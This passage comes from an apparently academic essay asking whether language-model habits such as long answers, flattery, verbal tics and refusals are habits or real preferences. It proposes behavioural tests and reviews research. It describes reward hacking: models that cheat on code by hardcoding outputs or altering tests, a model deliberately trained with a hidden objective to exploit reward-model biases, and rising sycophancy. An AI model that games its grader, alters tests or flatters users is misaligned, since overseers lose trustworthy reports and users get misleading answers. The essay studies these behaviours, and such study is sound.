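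A learned routine can imitate this kind of flexibility. Many assistants end their replies by offering more detail, and one that does so after every answer isn't responding to the obstacle. The researcher should block the usual means in an unfamiliar way and check that the assistant uses the alternative only when it serves the purpose. An assistant can also fail because it doesn't know how to attach a file, so the researcher should test that skill separately.

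Repeating the same action is weaker evidence of a held preference than trying a different approach. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) describes a task in which an agent builds a tower of blocks that collapses at a preset height, and the agent can then rebuild it or give up. In another task, the agent can measure a block's height as often as it likes, but each extra measurement adds less information. The paper treats persistence in both tasks as a sign of goal-directedness, but warns that a language model can get stuck repeating an output. A long series of measurements could therefore come from deliberation or from this kind of repetition.

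Some indirect evidence suggests that models keep users happy by avoiding conversations as well as by flattering them. In experiments by Wang and colleagues on revealed preferences, models tended to avoid questions whose honest answers would be unwelcome, as we would expect if they preferred not to disappoint people. However, the researchers didn't block flattery to see whether avoidance increased, and training could have produced the two behaviours separately.

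Bias substitution can also look like a model searching for other means. When developers penalise length and the policy becomes overconfident, the change comes from training, which made whatever scored well more probable over hundreds of updates. No version of the model had to compare routes to a high score while answering a question. Similarly, a species of bird can evolve longer beaks after its usual food disappears, without any bird deciding to look for other food. A test of means therefore has to keep the model's weights fixed and check whether the model changes its approach within a single conversation.

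### Accepting a cost

A useful test for telling a held preference from a habit is whether the model will give up more when more is at stake. A held preference should survive some sacrifice, but a habit can too, because it may not respond at all to what the model gives up.

We can write the chance of a long answer as

$$P(\text{long}) = \sigma(h + v\,b - k\,c)$$

where σ is the function that turns any number into a probability, *b* is how much the reader would gain from the detail, and *c* is what the detail costs. The number *h* is a fixed pull towards length, *v* is the weight of the reader's gain, and *k* is the weight of the cost. An assistant with *h* = 2 and *v* = *k* = 0 writes a long answer 88% of the time in every case. One with *h* = 0 and *v* = *k* = 1 also does so 88% of the time when the gain is 3 and the cost is 1, but only 12% of the time when the gain is 1 and the cost is 3.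 A researcher who tested only the first case couldn't tell them apart. If *k* is positive and *v* is zero, the assistant has a habit that gives way under pressure, which could easily pass for a preference that somebody has outbid.

The main difficulty is finding something that counts as a sacrifice for a language model. Telling it that each word costs a dollar may be no different from adding any other sentence to the prompt. A more convincing sacrifice would involve something else the assistant is trying to do. For example, it could have 1,000 words to share among ten users, so a long answer to one leaves less room for the others.

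*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* tests a related prediction, that a model will work harder for an outcome it prefers. Zhou and Ackerman gave seven models choices between outcomes, such as saving the lives of people from different countries or funding different policies. The utility scale they fitted for each model correctly predicted about 94% of choices it hadn't been fitted to. The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts and reports on technical failures, and translated texts from Chinese. Each prompt described a competition and promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. A panel of three language models compared entries written for high-ranked and low-ranked outcomes without seeing which was which.

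| Comparison | How often the first version won, leaving out ties |
|---|---|
| High-ranked outcome against low-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
| Urging the model to perform well against no urging | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer against "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful cause against no stated cause | 40.5% |

The preferred outcomes made no detectable difference to the results, even when the gaps in utility were larger. The models could have done better, since simply asking for better work improved the results in 25 of the 28 combinations of model and task. Their preferences were coherent but didn't lead them to try harder.

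The extra effort also partly overlapped with the habits being tested. Urging a model to do well added about 17 words to an essay and 66 to a failure report, and the judges tended to favour longer texts, so length may explain part of the improvement. The models might also have done no better because they didn't treat the promised funding as real.

Yet the harmful causes also existed only in the prompt, and they did affect the writing. Zhou and Ackerman removed outright refusals before the comparison, so the entries were worse even when the models had agreed to write them. Writing a weak entry could be a way to avoid helping a harmful cause without refusing. But every model was given the same harmful causes, not ones taken from its own ranking, and a disturbing sentence in the prompt could make the writing worse without serving any purpose.

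Slama and colleagues found that preference had at most a small effect on effort. In the model that showed the strongest relationship on reading questions, accuracy was 88.9% for the least preferred entities and 89.5% for the most preferred, a difference of about 64 answers in 9,427. Another model tended to do worse for entities it preferred. Their tests on complex agentic tasks covered only ten entities, so they could have missed a small effect. They suggest that helpfulness training may lead models to do well regardless of who benefits, or that the preferences may be learned associations too shallow to motivate anything. They think learned associations more likely explain their results overall.

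Wang and colleagues found that models avoid extra items more in tedious tasks than in creative ones of matched length. This is still the strongest evidence for something like a preference that weighs how burdensome a task is, though the risk of mistakes could also explain the result.

### Choosing the same feature in others' work

Somebody who values clear writing will usually want it from colleagues too. If an assistant prefers long answers, it should favour them when it compares two answers by other writers, and lengthen drafts it edits. An assistant that merely has a habit of producing long answers has no reason to do either.

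Several habits from earlier sections have already passed a version of this test. Commercial chat models acting as judges favoured flattery (in the comparisons by Bharadwaj and colleagues) and the Mandarin form of "not X, but Y". GPT-4 also favoured longer answers when it acted as a judge.

These results are weak evidence of preferences, because the same biased comparisons could teach a model matching habits for writing and judging. Failing the test is more informative. If an assistant wrote long answers but consistently chose short ones by others, it would be hard to argue that it wants long answers in general, although it might still like to write them itself.

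A better version would separate the surface feature from the substance. Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues (2025) developed a method for this in *Deep Value Benchmark*, although they used it to study what models infer about other people. For example, a patient might keep choosing doctors who take time to explain her options, all of whom happen to be family doctors. An assistant that picks her next doctor could go by the explanations or by the specialty. Her past choices fit both, so the only way to tell which one it uses is to have it choose between a family doctor who doesn't explain the options and a doctor from another specialty who does.

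In each trial, a model read between 5 and 40 choices by one user. For example, the user might always prefer a formal assistant that avoids harm to an informal one that acts fairly. The model then had to predict the user's choice between an informal assistant that avoids harm and a formal one that acts fairly. The trials covered 11 moral and social values, 20 surface features such as forms of address, and eight settings such as healthcare and finance. In separate checks, people could reliably tell which option reflected which value.

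If models relied equally on the value and the surface features, their predictions would follow the value half the time. Across nine models and more than 100,000 trials, predictions followed the value 30% of the time, and every model was below 50%. Showing the models more examples made no difference. In follow-up runs, the figure rose to 33% when the instructions told models to go by the value, and fell to 25% when they reasoned step by step first. Some of the reasoning mentioned the surface features, which may have drawn more attention to them. Predictions about users who favoured tradition followed the value 51% of the time.

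These results suggest that when a surface feature and a value predict somebody's choices equally well, language models tend to learn the surface feature. A reward model faces a similar problem when annotators pick answers that are both longer and better, although it learns by changing its weights, while the models in this test only read examples. The figures don't measure the models' own values, because a model could have excellent values and still be bad at guessing a stranger's. Going by the surface feature isn't always a mistake, since it fitted the choices perfectly and was easier to see. The researchers don't report how often people go by the value in the same test.

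The same method could test an assistant's own choices. Researchers could ask it to choose between a long, uninformative answer and a short, informative one, then repeat the question with the added detail that the reader will stop after 50 words. If the useful part of the longer answer comes late, that detail should change the choice of an assistant that favors answers the reader can learn from, but not the choice of one that responds only to length.

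### Acting where nobody asked

People often act on their values without being prompted. An assistant that wants readers to be well informed might point out that a form it is translating leaves out the filing deadline. An assistant that only has a habit of writing long answers probably wouldn't mention the omission, because a habit needs its usual cue.

For a pervasive habit, though, the cue may be present in almost every conversation, so the model can show the habit without being asked, as ChatGPT did when it mentioned goblins. To suggest a preference, an unrequested act therefore has to differ from the habitual behaviour and serve the same supposed end. Even then, the act could be another habit if developers trained the model to volunteer information.

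Slama and colleagues provide the closest evidence. They asked five models which of two entities a user should donate to and counted how often each model refused before giving a usable answer. All five refused more often when the entities ranked low in their own preferences, with rank correlations between .57 and .83, although nobody had told them to act on those preferences. Controversy could also explain this pattern, if controversial organisations both rank low and attract refusals because training taught models to be careful with them.

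When the models answered reading questions for a donation, the pattern did not hold. Three of the five sometimes failed to give a usable answer. One did so more often for entities it ranked low, another for entities it ranked high, and the third showed no clear pattern. A general preference for helping favoured organisations should have produced the same pattern in both settings.

Agents can also go out of their way for something useless. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, move through small grids to reach a goal. In grids where a locked door blocked the way, the agent collected the key in every run. When the researchers removed the door but left the key, the agent still picked it up in 17% of runs.

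This is close to a devaluation test, though the researchers don't present it as one. Removing the door made the key worthless, and the rate of collecting it fell from 100% to 17%, so most, but not all, of the behaviour depended on what the key was for. An observer who saw only the second set of grids might have thought the agent valued keys.

When the agent made a wrong move in the grids without a door, it moved towards the key 75% of the time. This is less striking than it sounds, because wrong moves were rare and a random step on an open grid brings an agent closer to any given square about half the time. In another set of grids, two routes to the goal were equally short and one had a useless key on it. The agent collected the key in 67.3% of runs. It reached the goal slightly less often than on the same grids without a key (71.4% against 75.5%), but with about 100 pairs of runs, the difference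 could be due to chance.

Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress, as in many games, and didn't always suppress the association when the key had no use. That would make the detours a habit from the training data. They studied one model in one kind of puzzle and didn't test this explanation. A researcher could test it by replacing the key with an unfamiliar object that also opens the door, then removing the door. If the model no longer made detours, the association with keys would be the likely cause.

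### Applying the tests to four behaviours

Refusing to cause harm is a useful comparison for the other habits, because developers train it on purpose and many people hope it reflects a real preference. If an assistant refuses in order to prevent harm, it should help once it learns that nobody could be hurt, and it should look for safer ways to meet a legitimate need. If it has only a habit of refusing, certain words might trigger a refusal, even when a programmer just wants to "kill" a frozen process.

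Devaluation is harder to interpret for refusals than for length. An assistant usually can't verify what a user tells it, and people who want dangerous information have good reason to claim it's for a novel. Continued refusal could therefore come from habit or from reasonable distrust. Researchers would need facts that make the request harmless whatever the user intends, as with the frozen process.

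The predictions in the table assume that long answers, flattery and the verbal tic are habits and that refusing to cause harm is a held preference. A result that contradicts a prediction would count against that assumption. Measurements exist for only five of the 20 cells, none of them in the devaluation row. Flattery has the most evidence against being a simple habit, since models also choose flattering answers written by others and avoid questions where they would have to disappoint someone. But separate habits could still explain these two behaviors.

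| Test | Long answers | Flattery | A verbal tic | Refusing to cause harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make the outcome worthless | Predicted: answers stay long when readers stop early | Predicted: praise continues when nobody will read it | Predicted: the word appears even in text that only a program reads | Predicted: refusals end when nobody could be hurt |
| Block the usual means | Predicted: the assistant stops at the word limit and attaches nothing | Measured in part: models avoid questions that call for unwelcome truths | Predicted: nothing replaces the word when developers ban it | Measured in part: models write worse entries for harmful causes even when they don't refuse |
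| Add a cost | Predicted: the reader's needs don't affect how much cost the assistant accepts | Predicted: praise takes up space even when it leaves less room for help | Predicted: the word stays as common when space is short | Predicted: the assistant gives up more to prevent greater harm |
| Offer a choice between others' work | Measured in part: GPT-4 favoured longer answers, which may also have been better | Measured: commercial models chose the flattering answer about 75–85% of the time | Measured for "not X, but Y" in Mandarin: two commercial models preferred it | Predicted: the assistant marks down harmful plans |
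| Leave an opening that nobody mentions | Predicted: the assistant doesn't lengthen other people's text | Predicted: the assistant does nothing else to please the user | Predicted: the assistant does nothing else to spread the word | Predicted: the assistant warns people about dangers it notices |

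## Whether a pervasive habit can be, or become, a preference

Suppose an assistant behaves exactly as the table predicts for a habit. It writes six paragraphs for readers who stop after 50 words, attaches nothing when it runs into a limit, and never lengthens anyone else's draft. Some philosophers would still hesitate to deny that it prefers long answers. It gives them on every subject, however the request is worded, and these philosophers think that having a preference just is showing such a pattern.

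### Preferences as patterns of behaviour

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel defends a view of this kind in *A Dispositional Approach to Attitudes* (2013). On his account, to have an attitude is to be disposed to act and react in the ways people regard as typical of it. Somebody who loves baseball watches games, brings it up at dinner and feels low when her team loses. She doesn't also need an inner record that baseball is good. Daniel Dennett reached a similar position in *The Intentional Stance* (1987). We often predict what a person, a dog or a chess computer will do by assuming that it has certain beliefs and desires and will act sensibly on them. Dennett held that anything whose behaviour this strategy predicts reliably enough really does have beliefs and desires.

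Armstrong and Mindermann proved that even a complete record of an agent's behaviour does not determine its aims. A dispositionalist can reply that once we know what the agent would do in every situation, we know what it wants, and the only choice left is how to describe it.

But persistence isn't enough on either philosopher's view. An attitude typically involves dispositions to act, think and feel in many different ways, and a thousand long answers show only one of them. Dennett pointed out that we could correctly predict that a lectern won't move by saying it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there, but we could have predicted this without attributing beliefs or desires to it. Likewise, saying that an assistant wants to write long answers adds nothing if it only predicts long answers. It would be useful if it also predicted that the assistant would add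 attachments, pad the texts it edits and prefer other people's long texts.

So a dispositionalist has no objection to the behavioural tests, which check for more of the pattern. The working definition of a held preference is also dispositional, since it describes what an agent would do if circumstances changed. The disagreement is over how much of the pattern an agent must show to count as having a preference.

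### Reasons and endorsement

One reply is that a preference has to respond to reasons. In *Putting Rationality in its Place* (1993), the philosopher Warren Quinn imagined a man who turns on every radio he finds switched off. The man doesn't want to hear music or news, or to end the silence. Quinn argued that this disposition gives him no reason to turn on radios. On an account like Quinn's, someone who prefers something sees some good in it, and the preference weakens if she learns she was wrong about that.

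A dispositionalist can answer that people want to do many things, such as hum, for no further reason. The usual response is that humming is pleasant, which is a reason to do it. That response is hard to apply to an assistant that might like writing at length for its own sake, because nobody knows whether anything in a language model functions like pleasure.

Another reply appeals to endorsement. In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), Harry Frankfurt described one addict who wishes his craving for a drug had no power over him, and another who has the same craving and is glad of it. Frankfurt thought the difference mattered a great deal, because only the second addict is moved by a desire he wants to be moved by. But he never denied that the first addict wants the drug, so we can't use endorsement to tell a habit from a preference. It is more useful for telling a mere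 preference from a value, at least for anyone who thinks that people endorse their values.

It is also hard to measure in a language model. If an assistant says that it tries to be concise and then writes six paragraphs, the statement came from the same policy as the paragraphs, and training may have rewarded both. A researcher could instead have the assistant choose which of its past answers to train its successor on. An assistant that kept writing long answers but chose the short ones would look a little like the first addict. Even that choice could reflect a habit of judging, so it would need the same checks as any other.

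### Where the dispute is only about words

Suppose the tests on long answers all come out as predicted for a habit. A dispositionalist might still say that the assistant has a very narrow preference for writing at length, while a defender of the reasons account would call this tendency a habit. In *Verbal Disputes* (2011), the philosopher David Chalmers suggests banning the disputed word and seeing whether any disagreement is left. Without the word "preference", both sides would describe this assistant the same way and expect the same transcripts from it, so they disagree only about what to call the tendency.

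The disagreement is about more than wording when someone draws a further conclusion from the word "preference". If it is bad for an agent to have its preferences frustrated, then anyone who calls verbosity a preference has to say whether a 50-word limit is bad for the assistant. That is an ethical question, which we can't answer by defining the word.

Flattery is harder to classify, because models also choose it in answers written by others and tend to avoid questions that call for unwelcome truths. This is much more of the behavior we expect from someone who wants to please. Flattery in current models may be one of the in-between cases that Schwitzgebel allows for, in which a person fits part of the typical pattern for an attitude and there is no further fact about whether she really has it.

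The accounts can also lead to different predictions. Suppose the user with the sonnet says she distrusts anyone who praises her work. If a wish to please causes all the flattering behaviour, the assistant should stop praising her and look for something else she would like. If praise and agreement are separate habits, as the evidence on their internal mechanisms suggests, the praise might continue, or stop without anything replacing it. Anyone who already counts the varied behaviour as a wish to please is predicting the first result, and could be wrong.

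### One aim behind many habits

Perhaps many habits serve one preference, though no single habit is itself a preference. A model might prefer a high score and be indifferent to length, praise and lists, but produce all three because it expects them to score well.

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) deliberately trained a model to exploit the biases of reward models. They first trained it on made-up documents describing 52 fictional biases, such as preferences for recipes that contain chocolate, Python code with variable names in an unusual style, and answers about sport that ask for the user's favourite team. They then trained it to exploit all but five of these biases, and the finished model exploited those five as well.

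To see why the five matter, write the chance that an answer contains feature *i* as

$$P(\text{feature } i) = \sigma(h_i + v\,b_i)$$

where *h<sub>i</sub>* is a separate pull towards that feature, *b<sub>i</sub>* is 1 if the model believes that reward models favour it and 0 otherwise, and *v* is the weight the model gives to scoring well. Suppose every *h<sub>i</sub>* starts at −3 and *v* at 0, so each feature appears in about 5% of the answers where it could. Training can make the exploited features common by raising their separate pulls to 0, or by raising the single number *v* to 3.

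| What training changed | Exploited feature | Held-out feature | Exploited feature, once the model learns that the bias is gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate pulls | 50% | 5% | 50% |
| The weight on scoring well | 50% | 50% | 5% |

A model with an aim has a reason to do whatever it believes will achieve that aim, including adding a feature it has only read about. Separate habits would not provide such a reason, so success on held-out biases is evidence of something shared, possibly a wish to score well.

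The model might instead have learned to behave like the AI systems in the documents, without aiming for high scores. In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) rebuilt the model from Llama 3.3 70B. They showed it several news articles, one of which revealed a new preference, such as a liking for bullet points, and then asked about an unrelated article. The preference was sometimes attributed to reward models and sometimes to somebody else, such as an academic reviewer or a mathematician. A model that aims for high scores should adopt the feature mainly when the preference is attributed to reward models. The Llama model adopted it only slightly more often in that case, with largely overlapping margins of error. In the original model, built on Anthropic's Haiku, this difference grew by 11 percentage points over training. The evidence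 for an aim is therefore fairly good in the original and weak in the copy, although the copy also exploited the held-out biases.

The copy did show signs that its habits shared a mechanism. Sheshadri and colleagues found one internal feature that became active when the model cited a country's population for no reason, used needless decimal places, recommended films or urged people to vote. The feature was also active on the documents that described the biases. But in the original Llama model, it responds mainly to technical and scientific text. A mechanism shared by many habits also does not necessarily represent a goal.

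The copy's training method also mattered. DPO increased exploitation of the held-out biases, while supervised fine-tuning on the high-scoring answers alone reduced it to below the level the model had reached from the documents alone. Sheshadri and colleagues suspect that their filter may have let through some answers that could have exploited a held-out bias but didn't, and fine-tuning on these would have taught the model not to exploit the biases. With DPO, usually neither answer in a pair would exploit the bias, so the comparison wouldn't teach the model to avoid it.

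None of this shows that ordinary training produces such an aim. The researchers supplied the list of biases, and they generated most of the candidate answers by telling the model to maximise its reward-model score and plan which biases to exploit. The winning answers therefore came largely from a model following these instructions, and training on the contrast could teach the policy to act as if it had been given them. Ordinary preference data contains no such instructions. A real assistant was probably trained on research papers about length bias and sycophancy, so it may hold some of the relevant beliefs, but they don't affect its answers if *v* is zero.

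### Whether exploiting one reward leads to exploiting others

If ordinary training does raise something like *v*, models that learn to exploit a faulty reward in one task, which researchers call *reward hacking*, should start doing it in others. In an early demonstration, Denison and colleagues (2024) trained assistants on a series of increasingly exploitable tasks. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes that work as progressing from simple ways of gaming a task to tampering with the reward itself.

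Later studies have used more ordinary starting points. Taylor and colleagues (2025) trained models on harmless tricks for scoring well. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) reports that these models then found new tricks and sometimes behaved harmfully in unrelated ways. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), models that had learned to cheat in a small test environment also cheated on HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems. They cheated less often on harder problems, possibly because those are also harder to cheat on.

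All of that concerns tasks with a test to beat. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) looked for a link between cheating on code and the habits users notice. They trained a model to get high scores on programming tasks, where it could cheat by hardcoding the expected outputs or altering the tests. Its rate of sycophancy rose from 36.2% to 58.7%, though the training didn't reward sycophancy. Training on sycophancy raised the rate of cheating on code from 4.2% to 28.3%.

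A general tendency to exploit rewards would explain both changes, but so would code training that left the model less sure of its answers in general. The sycophancy test measures whether a model keeps a correct answer when the user disagrees, and a less confident model gives way more easily even if it is no more eager to please. Beigi and colleagues compared the model only with its own starting point. Comparing it with a second model, trained for as long on code tasks that it couldn't cheat on, would show how much of the change came from cheating. They had also trained their model to evade a detector, which ordinary training doesn't do.

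Their detector uses a reward model's internal representations to distinguish exploitative answers from good ones. When trained on sycophancy, it detected padding fairly well, and vice versa, scoring 0.75 to 0.77, where 0.5 is chance. Between code and the other two, it scored only 0.55 to 0.62. Yet training on code cheating spread the most to other behaviour, so the spread in the policy doesn't seem to depend on the reward model representing the exploits similarly.

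Other results suggest limits to this. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) examined a version of OpenAI's o3-mini that hacked rewards and a version of GPT-4o fine-tuned on examples of reward hacking. Both scored 0% on the paper's main measure of misaligned behaviour, although an internal feature linked to a "toxic" persona was more active in the GPT-4o version. *Character training*, which teaches a model to act on written principles, also doesn't seem to prevent a disposition to exploit rewards from developing alongside the character it instils. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) took character-trained versions of an open OpenAI model and rewarded them for cheating on code. The models then cheated on new tasks whose tests contradicted the instructions.

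The evidence from ordinary training is mostly about models' knowledge of how they are judged. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) defines a *reward-seeker* as a model that works out how its grader judges and aims at those judgments directly. It cites findings that several frontier models, at points during their training, reasoned explicitly about what the grader would reward without special prompting. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) used direct questions to test how well models could represent an evaluator. In three families of small models, the instruction-tuned version scored higher than the base model, with the largest increase, from 0.65 to 0.82, in Llama 3. The paper distinguishes this ability from exploiting the evaluator.

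In terms of the formula, these findings are clearer evidence about *b* than about *v*. A student who asks what the examiner is looking for may want a high mark, or may only want to understand a badly worded question. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* provides more direct evidence about behaviour. In its comparison, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which was trained with reinforcement learning, exploited rewards much more often than its sibling DeepSeek-V3. But a model can learn ways to cheat without wanting a high score, just as it can learn to write lists.

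The goblins fit the single-aim account badly. OpenAI rewarded them only under the Nerdy prompt, yet they also appeared without it. A model that mentioned creatures to score well would have had no reason to mention them where they weren't rewarded, unless it couldn't tell the two settings apart. That seems unlikely, since the model could see the prompt. So even if some habits serve a wish for reward, others probably don't.

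### One signal, a value and a habit

The discussion so far has treated values and habits as alternatives, but the same training could produce both. In *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour*, Arora, Schluter and colleagues (2026) trained eight open models on 15 "values", which they define as traits that a model can express in text. These ranged from empathy and honesty to deception and violence. For each value, they collected pairs of answers in which only one expressed the trait, then used DPO to train the models to prefer that answer.

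Whichever value they chose, the models used more empathetic language and became more inclined to validate the user. Arora and colleagues take this as a sign of sycophancy. Validation is weaker evidence of sycophancy than agreement with a false claim, because telling an anxious person that her worry makes sense may be both kind and accurate. A study they cite provides more direct evidence. Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) trained models to sound warmer, and those models made more mistakes on factual questions and became more sycophantic.

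The earlier formula for correlated features shows how this can happen. If the reward gives empathy weight *a* and agreement no weight, average agreement still shifts by *as*/β, where *s* is the covariance of the two features. Empathetic answers often agree with the user, so *s* is probably positive, and a developer who rewards only empathy also gets more agreement. The developer would consider the empathy a value and the agreement an accident, though both result from the same weight *a*.

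If validation increased even in models trained on violence, empathy in the winning answers is unlikely to explain Arora and colleagues' results, and something common to all 15 runs is a more plausible cause. A run on randomly chosen pairs would help to identify it. Training also had a smaller effect than the word "induction" implies. In the three Instruct models, it raised the average share of answers that expressed the target value from just under 3% to about 4%, while an instruction in the prompt raised it to between 16% and 54%. The increase in validation for Mistral's Instruct model appeared in a version that had both the training and the prompt.

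Even so, a common origin means that tracing a disposition to a reward artifact can't settle whether it is now a habit or a preference. Gordon Allport, an American psychologist, argued in 1937 that motives can outgrow their causes. A man who first went to sea to earn a living may long for the sea after he retires. Similarly, a model might first learn to agree with users as an empty habit. Later training that rewarded users' satisfaction might build on that habit, until the model agreed when agreement would please users and found other ways to please them when it wouldn't. The habit would then be part of a held preference. Nobody has followed a language model through such a change. Researchers could look for one by running the same behavioural tests on checkpoints from successive stages of training.

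They could also look for the opposite case, in which a model trained to care about users ends up with only a caring manner. If the woman with the home office is frightened of an audit, a model that cares about her can acknowledge her fear and still tell her that she can't deduct the whole rent. A model with only the manner will acknowledge her fear but may get the deduction wrong.

### Whose preference it would be

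A chat assistant is usually one of many characters that a network can play. Developers train the network to play a helpful assistant by default, but a prompt can make it answer as a pirate or a villain. If the villain's preferences differ from the assistant's, it isn't obvious whether a preference belongs to the character or to the network.

In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) looked for preferences inside two open models, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B. They had each model choose between pairs of tasks and used the choices to estimate a utility for each task. They then trained a *linear probe*, a simple formula applied to the model's internal state, to predict those utilities. For Gemma, the probe's predictions correlated with the measured utilities at 0.87 on new tasks and 0.83 on topics left out of its training.

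The researchers then applied the assistant's probe to other characters. An "evil" character's preferences correlated slightly negatively with the assistant's (−0.15), so a probe that had learned only what the assistant likes should have had a similar correlation with the evil character's preferences. Instead, its predictions had a weak positive correlation with them (+0.24). When the researchers showed Gemma harmful and harmless replies, the probe rated the harmless ones higher under the assistant and the harmful ones higher under the evil character. A probe trained on a separate model's representations of the same text did not show this reversal.

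In Gemma, adding the probe's direction to one task and subtracting it from the other moved the chance of choosing the first task from about 5% to about 95%, averaged over six characters. The characters therefore seem to share some machinery for representing preferences, though their preferences differ. The researchers also looked for preferences that stay the same whichever character the model plays, and found no clear sign of any.

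This suggests an argument that turns the persistence test around:

1. A model's preferences change with the character it plays.
2. A tic stays the same.
3. So a disposition that survives a change of character is probably a tic.

If a tendency survives a change, that is evidence against its being a value only if habits survive such a change more often than values do. There are reasons to doubt that they do here.

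Nobody seems to have measured whether tics stay the same when a model's character changes. Gilg and colleagues studied choices between tasks, not word counts. The best-documented tic, ChatGPT's mentions of goblins, depended heavily on character and was far more frequent under the Nerdy prompt. An observer who compared only those rates would have attributed the goblins to one personality and, by this argument, might have called them a preference. But GPT-4.1 kept using em dashes when told not to, so some tics might well survive a change of character.

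The first premise is also doubtful. It holds for the preferences that Gilg and colleagues measured, but they mostly used prompted characters. The assistant's probe predicted almost nothing about the preferences of a version of Qwen fine-tuned into a sadist, and steering had no comparable effect in Qwen generally. More importantly, some values should survive a change of persona. An actor who won't hurt a real animal on stage, even when playing a villain, shows how much he cares about animals. Lee and colleagues similarly took a leaning that survived changes of persona as a sign of values, whereas the inverted test would take it as a sign of a tic.

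Which reading is right depends partly on whether the values in question belong to the character or to the network. If they belong to the character, a disposition that all the characters share doesn't distinguish any one of them, though each could still hold it as a value, just as most people dislike pain. If they belong to the network, the shared dispositions are the first place to look for them. Those dispositions could still be habits of the network, so an observer would need to know what they do for the character as well as whether they survive.

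Changing the character the model plays can help with that if the behaviour would defeat the new character's aims. Suppose a model plays a swindler who wants the woman with the home office to file a ruinous tax return, and the prompt doesn't mention style. If he still ends his advice by telling her to check with a qualified accountant, the caveat can't be a means to what he wants, because it makes the swindle less likely to succeed. It might be a habit, or it might show that something in the network is still trying to protect her. To distinguish these, the researcher could have the swindler give equally bad advice about a board game, where nobody needs protecting, and see whether the caveat still appears.

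Researchers could also use the probe to score matched answers with and without a tic, which Gilg and colleagues didn't do. If the model favours goblins, answers that mention them should score higher, and if it mentions them only out of habit, the scores should be about equal. A higher score would still need careful interpretation, because the same probe also separates true statements from false ones and may respond to several kinds of goodness.
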